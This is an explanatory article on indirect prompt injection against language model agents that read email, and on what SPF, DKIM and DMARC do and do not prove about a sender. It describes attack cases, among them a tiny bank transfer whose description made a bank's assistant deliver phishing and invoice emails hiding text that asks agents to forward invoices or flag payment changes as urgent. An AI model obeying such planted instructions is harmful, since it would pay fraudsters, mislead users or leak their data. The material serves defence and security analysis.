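# Authenticating where instructions come from when language model agents read untrusted messages

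## Why does an agent need to know who wrote an instruction?

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, a system that continues text, chooses actions for other software to carry out, such as searching a mailbox, sending a reply, editing a file or making a payment. Two parties normally have the right to direct it. The operator is the business or developer that deploys the agent and sets its standing rules, and the user is the person it works for. Much of what an agent reads, including emails, web pages, files and the output of software tools, often comes from third parties instead, and a stranger can put a sentence that looks like an order into any of it.

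Authentication means establishing who a message comes from. Email has long had this problem because a sender can type any name and address into the From line. Engineers later added three checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, to tie a message to a domain. An agent faces the same problem at every step because of how the surrounding software feeds text to the model.

### How an agent's input comes together

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. In an agent, the software around the model starts the sequence with the operator's rules, for example that payments above a certain sum need a manager's approval, and then adds the user's request. When the model's output is a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox for an invoice, the software runs the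 search and adds the result to the end of the sequence. The model then continues from there.

After t steps the input therefore looks like this:

x = (operator's rules, user's request, a₁, r₁, a₂, r₂, …, aₜ, rₜ)

Each a is something the model wrote, usually an action, and each r is what a tool returned. The model samples its next action from the probability distribution P(a | x), and every part of x can shift that distribution, including a part that a stranger wrote. Developers separate the parts with role tags, which label text as system, user, tool output or the model's own. But role tags are also just input, and nothing in the computation forces the model to give tool output less weight than the user's request. The model has to learn to do that in training.

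A stranger can manipulate a banking assistant with very little access. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test that their security firm, Blue41, ran for the digital bank Bunq. When a customer asks for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant fetches the records and passes them to the model with the question. Each record includes a description written by whoever sent the money. In the test, a two-cent transfer was enough to make the assistant deliver a phishing message to a customer who had asked only a routine question. The firm found this flaw in a commissioned test and reports no real attack on the bank's customers.

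### Commands and data

Indirect prompt injection is the name for this class of attack: someone places instructions in third-party content so that an agent reading it will follow them. In direct prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker types the instructions into the system's own input box, as Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, explains. (Usage varies. The email security company Sublime Security keeps "indirect" for text that aims to mislead an email filter, and uses "direct" for text that aims to make an agent do something.)

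People often compare the attack with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A careless web program builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, so a visitor who types SQL into the surname field can change what the command does. Programmers can reliably prevent this by having the program send the command first, with an empty slot for the surname. The database fixes the command's structure before the surname arrives, so it treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value to look up.

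Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls prompt injection roughly analogous to SQL injection, and acknowledges that prompt injection currently has no complete technical solution. The analogy is limited because a language model lacks the guarantee that a parameterized query gives a database, that whatever fills a slot will be treated as data. English has no reserved grammar that separates an order from a description of an order, and the model processes both in the same computation. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, quotes Apollo Raines, a software developer, as saying that a model cannot tell text it should read from instructions it should follow. That is somewhat too strong, since an agent does not always follow a planted instruction. As Underhill points out, the result depends on how the system handles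 untrusted text and what it has permission to do.

The second difference, which matters more for what follows, is that a database never has to follow an instruction contained in a surname, while an agent has to let some outside text steer its actions. An invoice, for example, is a request for money, and a user who tells an agent to pay one wants the agent to take the amount and the account number from the document. Security companies commonly advise that an agent should treat outside content as data and never as instructions; Barracuda, another email security company, gave that advice in October 2026, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). That advice is sound but incomplete, because how far an agent should let a text steer its actions depends on whose text it is.

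### Four questions about a message

A message that asks an agent to do something raises four questions. The first is who wrote it (authentication), the second is whether anyone has altered it since (integrity), and the third is whether the identified writer may ask for this (authorisation). The fourth is whether carrying out the request is wise, which is a matter of judgement and has no technical name.

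A message can pass one check and fail another. A letter may come from the right supplier but have one digit of the account number changed along the way. An employee may send a genuine request to see a colleague's salary without being allowed to see it. A finance director who is authorized to order a payment may order it twice by mistake.

Authorisation is a particular problem for agents because an agent has authority that the writer of a message may lack. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted system with many privileges that someone with few privileges persuades to act for them. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, a vendor's article, applies the idea to an agent that can release payments or change a supplier's bank details. The agent passes the permission check because it is supposed to have that access. Sublime Security's *Secure-by-Design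 Agents* (2026) describes a layer outside the model that checks only whether a request has the proper permissions, so clever wording cannot get past it. This is a good way to block actions the agent is never allowed to take, but it does not by itself stop a payment agent from paying the wrong person unless the permission also depends on who asked.

A digital signature can settle the first two questions. The signer holds two matching numbers, a secret key and a public key. The signer's software computes a short code, the signature s = Sign(secret key, text), and attaches it to the text. Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(public key, text, s), which comes out true only if s was made from that secret key and that exact text. Changing a single character makes the check fail, and nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature in any practical amount of time. The check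 proves that someone holding the secret key signed the text. To identify that person, the reader needs a trustworthy record of whose key it is, and even then the signer could be a thief who copied the key. A valid signature also doesn't show whether the text is true or whether the signer was entitled to give the instruction.

### The invoice from Alice

We will compare the defences using one example, in which a user tells an agent to pay the invoice that Alice at supplier.example has emailed. The mailbox contains four messages that appear to be from Alice, each with an invoice attached.

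| Message | Who wrote it | Address in the From line |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Alice | alice@supplier.example |
| Forged address | A stranger with no access to supplier.example | alice@supplier.example |
| Lookalike domain | A stranger who registered a similar domain | alice@suppliers.example |
| Hijacked mailbox | An intruder who has logged in to Alice's account | alice@supplier.example |

An agent could draw every correct conclusion from the evidence it has and still be unable to see who wrote the message it is reading.

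The perfect reader pays the genuine invoice. The user's request lets Alice specify only the amount, the account and the due date of this one bill. If her email also asked for the user's customer list, the perfect reader would not send it and would tell the user about the request. If the invoice looked like a copy of one the user paid last month, it would ask before paying again.

The message with the forged address may match Alice's style exactly, and may even reproduce a real invoice with only the account number changed, but neither shows that Alice sent it. The From line is only the writer's claim, and the message came from a system that is not authorized to send mail for supplier.example. The perfect reader makes no payment based on the message and warns the user.

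A message from the lookalike domain passes a test of whether it came from the domain in its From line, because the stranger does control suppliers.example. The perfect reader must also compare that domain with the one the user named. The two differ by a letter, so the reader declines.

The hijacked mailbox is the hard case. The account is Alice's, the domain is her company's, and any signature that the company's mail system adds is valid. Checking the sender can't distinguish this message from a genuine one, so the perfect reader examines the request. If the invoice names the account that the user has always paid, the money goes to the real supplier and the intruder gains nothing from the payment. If it names a new account, the perfect reader holds the payment and confirms the change with Alice by a route that the intruder does not control, such as a telephone number from an old contract.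 It has to do the same when Alice's company really does change banks, because the two cases look alike, so even a perfect reader will sometimes keep an honest supplier waiting.

All of this follows the ordinary pattern of payment fraud. Criminals impersonate or take over a legitimate account, often a supplier's or an executive's, to redirect payments, according to Australia's cyber security agency as reported in Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*. About 34% of firms report at least one account takeover a month, according to Barracuda figures in Digitalisation World's *Barracuda Networks highlights rising email threats in 2026 report*. ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* recounts how Barracuda's researchers demonstrated in August 2026 that an intruder could misuse email accounts with AI tools attached.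 Traditional security systems missed the activity because every message came from a genuine, properly authenticated account.

### The email campaigns of autumn 2026

Most invoice fraud still targets people. In September 2026 Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails whose sender posed as the chief executives of the target companies and pressed their accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. To make the request believable, the sender included a fabricated invoice and a forwarded email thread with ServiceNow, a real software company. In October two security companies reported fraudulent emails that also contained text for AI assistants that human readers could not see.

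Barracuda published its findings on October 7. By Mascellino's account, the company analysed a message that looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. The message carried an attachment that would lead to stolen passwords or malware. In case the recipient ignored the attachment, the message also contained hidden text that might make an assistant summarising the inbox present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda gave another example closer to Alice's invoice, in which hidden text in an invoice email told the assistant to list a change to a vendor's payment details as a priority task. Arntz comments that the attacker wants the employee to receive the request as the assistant's own recommendation. A person who would distrust the email may well trust the summary, which no longer shows who asked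 for the change.

Sublime Security's report, *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*, followed on October 26. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) gives the details. On October 22, Sublime saw fake invoices for about $88,000, apparently from a North American cybersecurity firm, reach financial controllers. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the controller's own company, offered a 10% discount that would soon expire, and included an invented chain of earlier replies. The sender also used hidden text to ask any agent reading the mailbox to pass the invoice along inside the company, towards the people or software that pay the bills.

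An agent that handles invoices might ordinarily grant this modest request. But the forwarded invoice would arrive from the controller's real mailbox, so an outsider's message would now have a genuine internal sender.

Neither Mascellino nor Trent names an agent that obeyed the hidden instructions. Sublime Security tried the message on several models, and Trent reports that some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. None of these reactions is the forwarding the attacker wanted. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it reported was. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, which is a reason to give their observations more weight than their forecasts.

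Other evidence from the past year points the same way. Underhill writes that Proofpoint, also a security company, found in July 2026 that criminals were selling tools for indirect prompt injection from about $150 a month, but had not established that anyone was using such attacks widely. Some hidden text in email has nothing to do with agents. Microsoft (2026) searched for concealed AI instructions and found finance-themed phishing whose senders were using the same kind of concealment to get past filters. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* reported in May that hidden text aimed at AI-based filters made up under 1% of the traffic Sublime Security saw. A researcher who had watched that tactic told IT Brew, "We did not see it work."

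Hidden instructions in an email can work against an agent with access to a mailbox. The security company Darktrace describes a flaw in ChatGPT that let a single email with such instructions extract personal data through an agent connected to the user's mail. The flaw came to light in September 2025, and OpenAI has since fixed it. Neither Mascellino nor Trent names an agent that obeyed the October emails, but one could have done so unnoticed, because the recipient cannot see the instruction and an invoice forwarded by an assistant looks like routine work.

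## What do SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove about an email?

Mail servers exchange messages using SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. Engineers standardized SMTP in 1982 for a small research network whose members trusted each other, and it gave them no way to check who a sender was (Portland State University, *Email Security*, course page). SPF, DKIM and DMARC were added later. SPF lets a receiving server check which machine a message came from, and DKIM lets it check whether the text has changed. DMARC connects those results to the address that the reader sees. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), or RFC 9989, sets out the current rules for DMARC.

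### Two addresses that the sender supplies

An email has two sender addresses. To deliver a message, a server connects to the recipient's server and gives its own name, then the sender's address in the MAIL FROM command, then the recipient's address. The MAIL FROM address is called the envelope address, and mail servers send notices of failed delivery to it. The server then transmits the message, which begins with headers such as From, To, Subject and Date. The recipient sees the address in the From header.

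The envelope sender and the From line often differ for honest reasons. If Alice posts to a mailing list, the list's server sends each subscriber a copy with the list's address on the envelope, so that failure notices go to the list, but it may leave Alice's address in the From line. SMTP doesn't require the two addresses to match or either one to be true. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, notes that any sending machine can use any domain in both places.

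The recipient's server can see the numerical IP address that the connection comes from. The sender can't just make this address up, because the two machines could not exchange replies if it were false. The server can also consult DNS, the Domain Name System, a public directory of information about domains. Only the owner of supplier.example, or someone the owner has given access, can publish entries under that name, so a stranger who forges Alice's address has no control over them.

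Suppose that Alice's company has published the three invented entries below (a real key would be much longer).

| Name in DNS | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| supplier.example | v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all | SPF: lists the machines that may send mail |
| june._domainkey.supplier.example | v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIBIjANBg… | DKIM: gives the public key |
| _dmarc.supplier.example | v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@supplier.example | DMARC: gives the policy and an address for reports |

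### SPF checks the sending server

SPF stands for Sender Policy Framework. The domain's owner publishes a list of machines that may send its mail, and the receiving server compares each incoming connection with that list. For Alice's genuine invoice the check goes like this:

1. Her company's mail server connects from 192.0.2.10 and gives alice@supplier.example as the envelope address.
2. The user's mail server takes the domain from that address and looks up the SPF entry for supplier.example.
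3. It finds 192.0.2.10 in the entry, so the result is a pass.

The "-all" at the end of the entry means no other machine may send for the domain. If the forger connects from 203.0.113.5 with Alice's address on the envelope, the result is a "fail". An owner who isn't sure the list is complete can choose a weaker ending, which produces a "softfail", meaning the machine is probably not authorized. A domain with no SPF entry produces "none". Kitterman defines these results but lets the receiving server decide what to do about them.

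But the forger doesn't have to put Alice's address on the envelope. Suppose the forger owns mailer.example, publishes an SPF entry authorizing their machine to send mail for it, and uses that domain on the envelope instead. The SPF check passes even though the From line still shows alice@supplier.example, because SPF doesn't check the From line.

Kitterman recommends against comparing the server with the From domain's list of authorized machines, because this gives wrong results in known cases such as mailing lists. A mailing list's server is not among the machines that Alice's company has authorized, so every message she posted there would look like a forgery.

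Forwarding can make a genuine message fail SPF even when the server checks only the envelope. Suppose Alice sends an invoice to the user's old university address, which forwards mail to a current mailbox. The university's server connects from its own IP address and usually leaves Alice's address on the envelope, so the invoice fails. Herr and Levine describe the same problem for a bank that writes to its customers at alumni addresses.

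An SPF pass is also weaker evidence when the domain owner authorizes many addresses. According to Herr and Levine, many owners have published SPF entries that cover very large ranges of addresses, and any machine in those ranges can get a pass. The working group that revised DMARC discussed removing SPF from it but could not agree.

### DKIM checks the text

DKIM, short for DomainKeys Identified Mail, adds a digital signature to the message. The signature usually comes from the company's mail server, which signs on behalf of the domain; Alice herself does nothing. Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, define a header line, DKIM-Signature, that the server attaches to the message. Its main parts are these:

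- **d** is the domain that takes responsibility for the message, here supplier.example.
- **s** is the selector, which picks out one of the domain's keys, here june.
- **h** lists the headers that the signature covers, for instance From, To, Subject and Date.
- **bh** is a hash of the body, a short code that software computes from the text and that comes out differently if the text changes.
- **b** is the signature itself.

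If H is the hash function, the server computes

bh = H(body)

m = H(headers listed in h, DKIM-Signature line with b left blank)

b = Sign(secret key, m)

The body needs no signature of its own, because bh sits in the DKIM-Signature line and the second hash covers that line.

The user's mail server reads d and s and fetches the public key from june._domainkey.supplier.example. It then hashes the body it received and compares the result with bh. Finally, it recomputes m and uses the public key to check b. The body includes any attachments, so the check covers the account number in Alice's attached invoice.

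Mail systems often make harmless changes to a message in transit, such as altering the spacing, so a signer can choose a relaxed setting that ignores them. A riskier option lets the signer sign only the first part of the body, so that a mailing list can add a footer without breaking the signature. Anyone else can add text there too, and if the signed length is zero, an attacker can replace the entire body and the signature will still be valid. Crocker and colleagues tell signers to be extremely wary of this option.

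The signature must cover the From header, but d may be any domain. Crocker and colleagues deliberately separate the signer from the supposed author so that a mailing list or forwarding service can also sign what it passes on. The forger can therefore publish a key for mailer.example and use it to sign a message whose From line reads alice@supplier.example. The signature will be valid, but it proves only that mailer.example signed a message containing that From line, not that the line is true.

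An invalid DKIM signature isn't evidence of forgery, because relays sometimes break signatures by accident. Under the DKIM specification, receivers should treat a message with only broken signatures like a message with none. The specification describes DKIM as a "sufficient" way to show authenticity and refers readers who want strong proof of authorship to OpenPGP and S/MIME.

### DMARC ties the results to the From line

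In the example so far, the forger's message appears to come from Alice, but it passes SPF and has a valid DKIM signature, both for mailer.example. DMARC deals with this by requiring at least one of the verified domains to match the author domain, which is the domain in the From address. Herr and Levine acknowledge that people have forged the From line throughout the history of email. DMARC uses it anyway because readers rely on it to see who wrote to them and because it is the only identifier that every message must contain.

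Call the author domain A, the envelope domain E and the signing domain D. A message passes DMARC if A has a DMARC entry that applies to it and at least one of these two conditions holds:

- SPF passes for E, and E aligns with A.
- A DKIM signature from D is valid, and D aligns with A.

The user's mail server first takes A from the From line and looks for an entry at _dmarc.supplier.example. It then compares A with each domain that SPF or DKIM has verified. A single match is enough to pass, even if the other check failed or the message has other signatures that don't match.

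Every message in the next table has alice@supplier.example in its From line.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice, sent directly | Pass for supplier.example | Valid for supplier.example | Pass |
| Genuine invoice, relayed by the university | Fail | Valid for supplier.example | Pass |
| Forgery with supplier.example on the envelope | Fail | No signature | Fail |
| Forgery with mailer.example on the envelope | Pass for mailer.example | Valid for mailer.example | Fail |

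The relayed invoice passes because the university's server didn't change the text, so the DKIM signature is still valid. This is why RFC 9989 forbids domains with a reject policy from relying on SPF alone. A relayed message with a valid signature can still be rejected, though, because some servers reject messages that fail SPF as soon as they see the envelope, before they receive the text or run the DMARC check.

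A legitimate message can also produce the results in the last row. Suppose Alice's company hires an invoicing service that sends bills under her address but uses its own domain in the envelope and the signature. SPF passes and the signature is valid, but DMARC fails. The company can fix this by publishing a second public key under supplier.example and letting the service sign with the matching secret key. Selectors exist partly for this purpose.

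Some messages get neither a pass nor a fail. If supplier.example had no DMARC entry, all four messages, including both forgeries, would get the result "none", because the receiving server would have no policy to apply. The server also can't return a pass or fail if a DNS lookup it needs doesn't complete. Software that treats everything except a fail as safe would let these messages through.

### Relaxed and strict alignment

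So far "match" has meant that two domains are identical. RFC 9989 calls that strict alignment, and also defines a looser version. Under relaxed alignment, two domains match if they have the same organizational domain, which is roughly the highest name in the hierarchy that the same organization controls. For mail with supplier.example in the From line, the two versions give these results:

| Domain verified by SPF or DKIM | Relaxed | Strict |
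|---|---|---|
| supplier.example | Aligned | Aligned |
| billing.supplier.example | Aligned | Not aligned |
| suppliers.example | Not aligned | Not aligned |
| mailer.example | Not aligned | Not aligned |

The domain owner chooses strict or relaxed alignment in the DMARC entry, separately for SPF and DKIM. Relaxed is the default, and Herr and Levine report that nearly all owners find it sufficient. Relaxed alignment is convenient because companies often send newsletters or bills from a subdomain while showing the main domain to the reader.

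To find the organizational domain, the receiving server looks for a DMARC entry under the full domain name, then removes the leftmost part and looks again. For billing.supplier.example, it checks _dmarc.billing.supplier.example, _dmarc.supplier.example and _dmarc.example. It normally picks the shortest name that has an entry, here supplier.example, although a domain owner can use a tag to set the boundary elsewhere. The server makes at most eight lookups, because an attacker could otherwise tie it up by sending mail from very long domain names.

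Relaxed alignment can let whoever controls a subdomain impersonate addresses at the parent domain. Suppose the company hands control of events.supplier.example to an outside agency. The agency can publish an SPF entry for that subdomain, and mail it sends as alice@supplier.example can then pass DMARC, although nobody at the company authorized it to write as Alice. Herr and Levine advise domain owners who face this risk to keep control of their subdomains and to consider strict alignment.

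### What happens when a message fails

The owner's DMARC entry includes a policy for mail that fails:

- **None** expresses no preference about what the receiver should do.
- **Quarantine** means that the owner considers the message suspicious, and receivers commonly put such mail in a spam folder.
- **Reject** means that the owner takes the failure as a clear sign that someone has used the domain without permission.

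The DMARC policies "quarantine" and "reject" count as enforcement if they also cover the domain's subdomains. Domain owners often start with "none" and ask for reports to see which of their own messages would fail.

All three policies are requests. Alice's company has asked for rejection, but the user's mail server makes the final decision, and RFC 9989 says a server must not reject a message solely because of that request. If the server has no other information, it must treat the message as if the policy were quarantine. The forged invoice might then sit in the spam folder, where an agent that searches every folder could still read it.

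This caution is needed because genuine mail can fail too. Suppose Alice posts to a mailing list that adds an unsubscribe line to the end of each message. The added line breaks her company's signature, and the envelope carries the list's domain, so neither SPF nor DKIM gives a domain that aligns with hers. Herr and Levine therefore write that a failing message is "not necessarily associated" with the author domain, which is a weaker claim than calling it forged. They also advise against publishing a reject policy for domains whose users may post to mailing lists. By that advice, the entry for supplier.example is too strict unless the company keeps its staff from posting to such lists.

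According to the document, few receivers take a careful second look at a message that fails DMARC. It says that servers frequently reject mailing list messages that still have the original From line, and that its advice is unlikely to change this. An agent's operator should not assume that a failing message has already been checked carefully.

### What a pass means

According to Herr and Levine, a pass "indicates only that the use of the Author Domain has been validated", meaning that the domain's owner has authorized this use of its name. They add that the result is not a judgement of the message's value or of the owner, and that a receiver may still quarantine or reject a message that passes. A pass is useful mainly because it gives the receiver a reliable name to attach a reputation to. If supplier.example has sent honest invoices for years, the receiver can take that record into account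 when a new message passes, and a forgery that fails doesn't damage the record.

The word "authorized" can mislead here, because the owner of supplier.example has only authorized certain servers to send mail under that name. Permission to direct a payment has to come from the user or the operator.

A DMARC pass also doesn't prove that the text is unaltered, because a message can pass on SPF alone, with no DKIM signature to check the text against. In that case, the recipient knows only that an authorized server delivered the message. To confirm that nobody has altered the account number since the supplier's server sent the invoice, the software around the agent should look for a valid DKIM signature from supplier.example that covers the whole body.

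DMARC relies on DNS throughout, so its results are only as trustworthy as the DNS answers the receiving server gets. Someone who can forge those answers can make a stranger's mail look aligned or Alice's mail look unaligned. Domain owners can protect their DNS records by signing them with DNSSEC.

RFC 9989 deliberately leaves out several things, including the display name, which is the readable name beside the address in the From line. A stranger can put Alice's full name there, use an address at their own domain, and still pass DMARC. Herr and Levine describe such attacks as increasingly common and outside DMARC's scope. DMARC therefore doesn't protect software that finds "the email from Alice" by searching for her name.

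SPF, DKIM and DMARC don't detect lookalike domains either. The stranger who registered suppliers.example can publish the DNS records for it, so the lookalike invoice passes all three checks.

DMARC doesn't analyze content, so an email with hidden instructions for an agent passes as easily as one without them. A valid DKIM signature also doesn't show who wrote each sentence. If Alice forwards a stranger's email, her company's server signs the whole message, including the stranger's words. An agent that treated everything in a verified email as coming from Alice would give the stranger's words the same authority as hers.

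Finally, the checks don't authenticate any identity more specific than a domain. In alice@supplier.example, they cover supplier.example but not alice. DKIM has an optional field in which the signer can name a user, but the name need not correspond to any mailbox, and Crocker and colleagues warn against relying on it. They recommend that a company's outgoing server confirm who is submitting a message before signing it. This can stop a colleague from writing as Alice, but the recipient can't tell from a DMARC pass whether the server made this check. At a public mail provider, where anyone can open an account, the sender could be any of millions of people.

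The designers of DMARC considered including S/MIME, which lets individual users sign their own mail, but decided against it. According to Herr and Levine, this was mainly because S/MIME authenticates users, whereas DMARC deals with domains, and because S/MIME requires a system for distributing keys to recipients, which has often been enough to stop people from adopting it. Some sectors, such as government, use S/MIME extensively, but the internet at large does not. For most email, then, the checks authenticate only the domain, so the invoice from Alice's hijacked mailbox passes all three, just as her genuine one does.

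## Why did email authentication spread so slowly and unevenly?

The checks can help with Alice's invoice only if her company has published its entries and the user's mail server looks them up. In August 2026, more than twenty years after engineers first proposed SPF, about two in five of the most popular web domains had no DMARC entry (Chenard, 2026, *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*). Slow standards work explains a little of the delay, but the larger reasons are that domain owners do the work of setting up checks that mostly protect other people, and that strict policies block legitimate mail.

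### The standards, from 2006 to 2026

Engineers began work on SPF in the early 2000s and on DKIM in 2004. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued SPF as an experiment in 2006 and put it on the standards track only in 2014. DKIM reached the standards track in 2007, and its current specification dates from 2011.

DMARC followed in 2012 (Ashiq, Li and colleagues, 2023, *You've Got Report*). Its first RFC, RFC 7489, came out in March 2015 as an informational document rather than an IETF standard. Herr and Levine finished the last draft of its replacement in April 2025. It was published in May 2026 as RFC 9989, a Proposed Standard, which is the first level of the standards track (RFC Editor, 2026).

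Large companies began using DMARC before it was a formal standard. Yahoo adopted a reject policy in 2014, before even the informational RFC was published, and about half of popular domains already had a DMARC record when RFC 9989 was published.

### Owners pay and recipients benefit

In *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, Hu, Peng and Wang (2017) investigated why so few domains used the checks. They wrote to the administrators of 4,000 popular domains, and nine agreed to answer questions. Nine volunteers can't show how common each reason is, but they described their reasons in useful detail.

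One participant in Hu and colleagues' study said that an email provider has little motive to publish an SPF entry, though it wants the people who write to its customers to publish theirs. The entry protects other companies' users from forged mail and gives its owner only a better reputation. The participants' own services fit this account. Of the eight tested, seven checked incoming mail with all three protocols, but only three had published both an SPF and a DMARC entry.

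Publishing also takes more work than the short entries suggest. Before asking receivers to reject failing mail, the owner has to find every system that legitimately sends under its name. One participant explained that a department in a large university may have bought an email marketing tool without telling the central IT staff. If the owner overlooks a system, receivers may discard its legitimate mail, and the participants saw the fear of this as a reason for weak policies. Some participants also had to go through another organisation to change their DNS entries.

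Hu and colleagues adapt an economic model in which a protocol spreads only if the benefit to each adopter exceeds the cost. A simplified version for one domain owner is

value of enforcement = r(V − L) − C

Here C is the cost of setup, and r is the share of receivers that act on the owner's policy. V is what the owner would gain if all receivers blocked forgeries of its domain, and L is what it would lose if they all blocked the legitimate mail it had failed to authenticate. When r is small, the owner spends C and gains almost nothing. When r is large, enforcement makes sense for a bank that criminals impersonate every day, but not for a university that has yet to find all its senders, because its L may be greater than its V. More checking by receivers can therefore make some owners more cautious about enforcement.

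Domain owners often don't set up email authentication even when they send no mail that it could block. Forgers can still use a domain that never sends mail, and its owner can publish one short SPF entry saying that no machine may send for it. But *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a scan of 12 million domains, found an SPF entry at only 10.4% of the domains that had no server for receiving mail. About half of those entries ruled out all sending.

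### Why receivers accept unauthenticated mail

A receiver could stop many forgeries by refusing all mail that fails to authenticate, but it would lose legitimate mail too. In *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that SPF, DKIM or both authenticated 94.4% of the messages arriving at Gmail in April 2015. A strict rule would have refused the other 5.6%. A person who gets 100 messages a day would lose five or six of them at that rate, and would blame the mail provider if one of them mattered.

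Receivers therefore let most such mail through, and two administrators in Hu and colleagues' study pointed out that a domain without entries usually suffered no penalty. Another said that fetching a message from the spam folder is sometimes easier than getting the sender to fix an SPF entry. This leniency gave owners little reason to publish entries, and receivers had to stay lenient because so many owners had not published them.

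DMARC partly solves this problem because it lets a receiver be strict with one domain at a time. A receiver can infer very little from a missing signature if the sender's domain has no policy. But if supplier.example has announced a reject policy, a missing signature is a good reason for suspicion, whatever other domains do. This made DMARC useful to Gmail early on. In April 2015 only 1.1% of the top million domains with mail servers had a DMARC entry, but Durumeric and colleagues found that 26.1% of Gmail's incoming messages came from a domain that had one. The share of messages was so much higher because a few very large senders had adopted DMARC.

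Anyone can count DMARC records, since DNS is public. Researchers can learn whether a receiver checks them only by sending it test messages or asking its staff, so there are far fewer figures on receivers. But fewer companies now decide whether to check. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found that, among the top million domains in July 2026, Google received the mail for 21.8% of those with mail servers and Microsoft for 16.8%. The share that ran their own servers had fallen from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4%.

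### How many domains take part

Many more domains have a DMARC entry than have one set to enforcement, and reports of "adoption" often give only the first number. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) repeated the count of the top million domains in 2017. Several scans cover 2026, some by companies that sell DMARC services. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) covers 1.8 million domains, and DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers 5.5 million. In the table, the last two percentages in each row are shares of all domains in the sample.

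| Date | Sample | Any DMARC entry | Quarantine or reject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Top million, those with mail servers | 1.1% | 0.3% | Durumeric and colleagues |
| 2017 | Top million, those with mail servers | 5.5% | – | *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* |
| Early 2026 | Top 1.8 million | 52.1% | 22.9% | EasyDMARC |
| February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 12.8% | DMARCguard |
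| July 2026 | Top million | about 46% | about 22% | Berezin |
| August 2026 | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | 58.1% | about 37% | Chenard |

Much of the difference among the 2026 figures comes from how popular the scanned domains are, because popular domains are more likely to adopt email authentication. Popularity can't explain all of it, since EasyDMARC found a higher share in 1.8 million domains than Berezin did in one million. The two must have chosen or counted domains differently, so a gap of a few points between any two of these scans means little.

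Estimates of enforcement also depend on how it is defined. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, scanned the top 100,000 domains every day from April to December 2025. The share with a DMARC entry rose from 55.6% to 58.4%, close to Chenard's figure. But in April 2025 only 47% of the valid entries consistently specified quarantine or reject, while Chenard counts 64% of entries as enforcing sixteen months later. Some owners may have tightened their policies in between. Länge and colleagues also count a domain as unprotected if its subdomains have the policy "none", because a forger can then invent a subdomain and send email from it.

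SPF is more common than DMARC. *Lazy Gatekeepers* found SPF on 79.3% of the top million domains with mail servers, up from 47% in 2015. Nobody can make the same count for DKIM, because looking up a key requires the selector, which appears only in a signed message.

Adoption is uneven even among popular sites. Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026), which covers the same scan as Chenard's article, reports that among domains that publish DMARC, 83.4% of those in the top 1,000 enforce it, compared with 57.4% of those near rank 100,000. Domains that use Microsoft 365 for incoming mail publish DMARC far more often than average (89.4% after adjusting for rank), though Chenard warns that this doesn't show that the provider is the cause. Individual industries can be further behind. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) looked at 129 organisations in March 2026 and found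 that 60% had no DMARC record or one with the policy "none".

All these samples favour well-known organisations. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022), a European study that scanned registered domains much more broadly, found DMARC records on 3% of them. Many registered domains have never sent an email, so that figure is a poor guide to the typical supplier, but a small supplier is unlikely to be in the top 100,000 either. An agent that refused every invoice without a DMARC pass would refuse many legitimate ones.

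### Monitoring mode

In what Herr and Levine call monitoring mode, a domain owner keeps the policy at "none" and studies the reports that receivers send back. The reports list the servers that send mail under the domain's name and show whether that mail passes, so the owner can find a forgotten marketing tool before a strict policy blocks its mail. Monitoring may take many months for a domain that sends some of its mail only occasionally.

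Most domain owners who start this process are slow to finish it. Of the domains that Länge and colleagues followed, 19,625 collected reports in April 2025 but had a policy that amounted to "none". By December, 2,225 of them (11%) had moved to quarantine or reject for all their mail. The researchers also saw some domains move from a full reject policy to "none" or to no entry at all.

Other owners never started monitoring. Chenard found that 20.7% of domains with a DMARC entry gave no address for summary reports. The most common entry in Berezin's data, used by 58,064 domains, contains only the version number and the policy "none". It doesn't ask receivers to block forgeries or to report them to the owner. Berezin thinks owners copied it to satisfy a checklist, which seems likely given how many used the same text.

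Under a "none" policy, the receiving server can still run the full DMARC check and record a pass or a fail. The operator of a payment agent could therefore require a pass before the agent acts on any invoice from supplier.example, without waiting for the supplier to adopt a stricter policy.

### Mailing lists and Yahoo's reject policy

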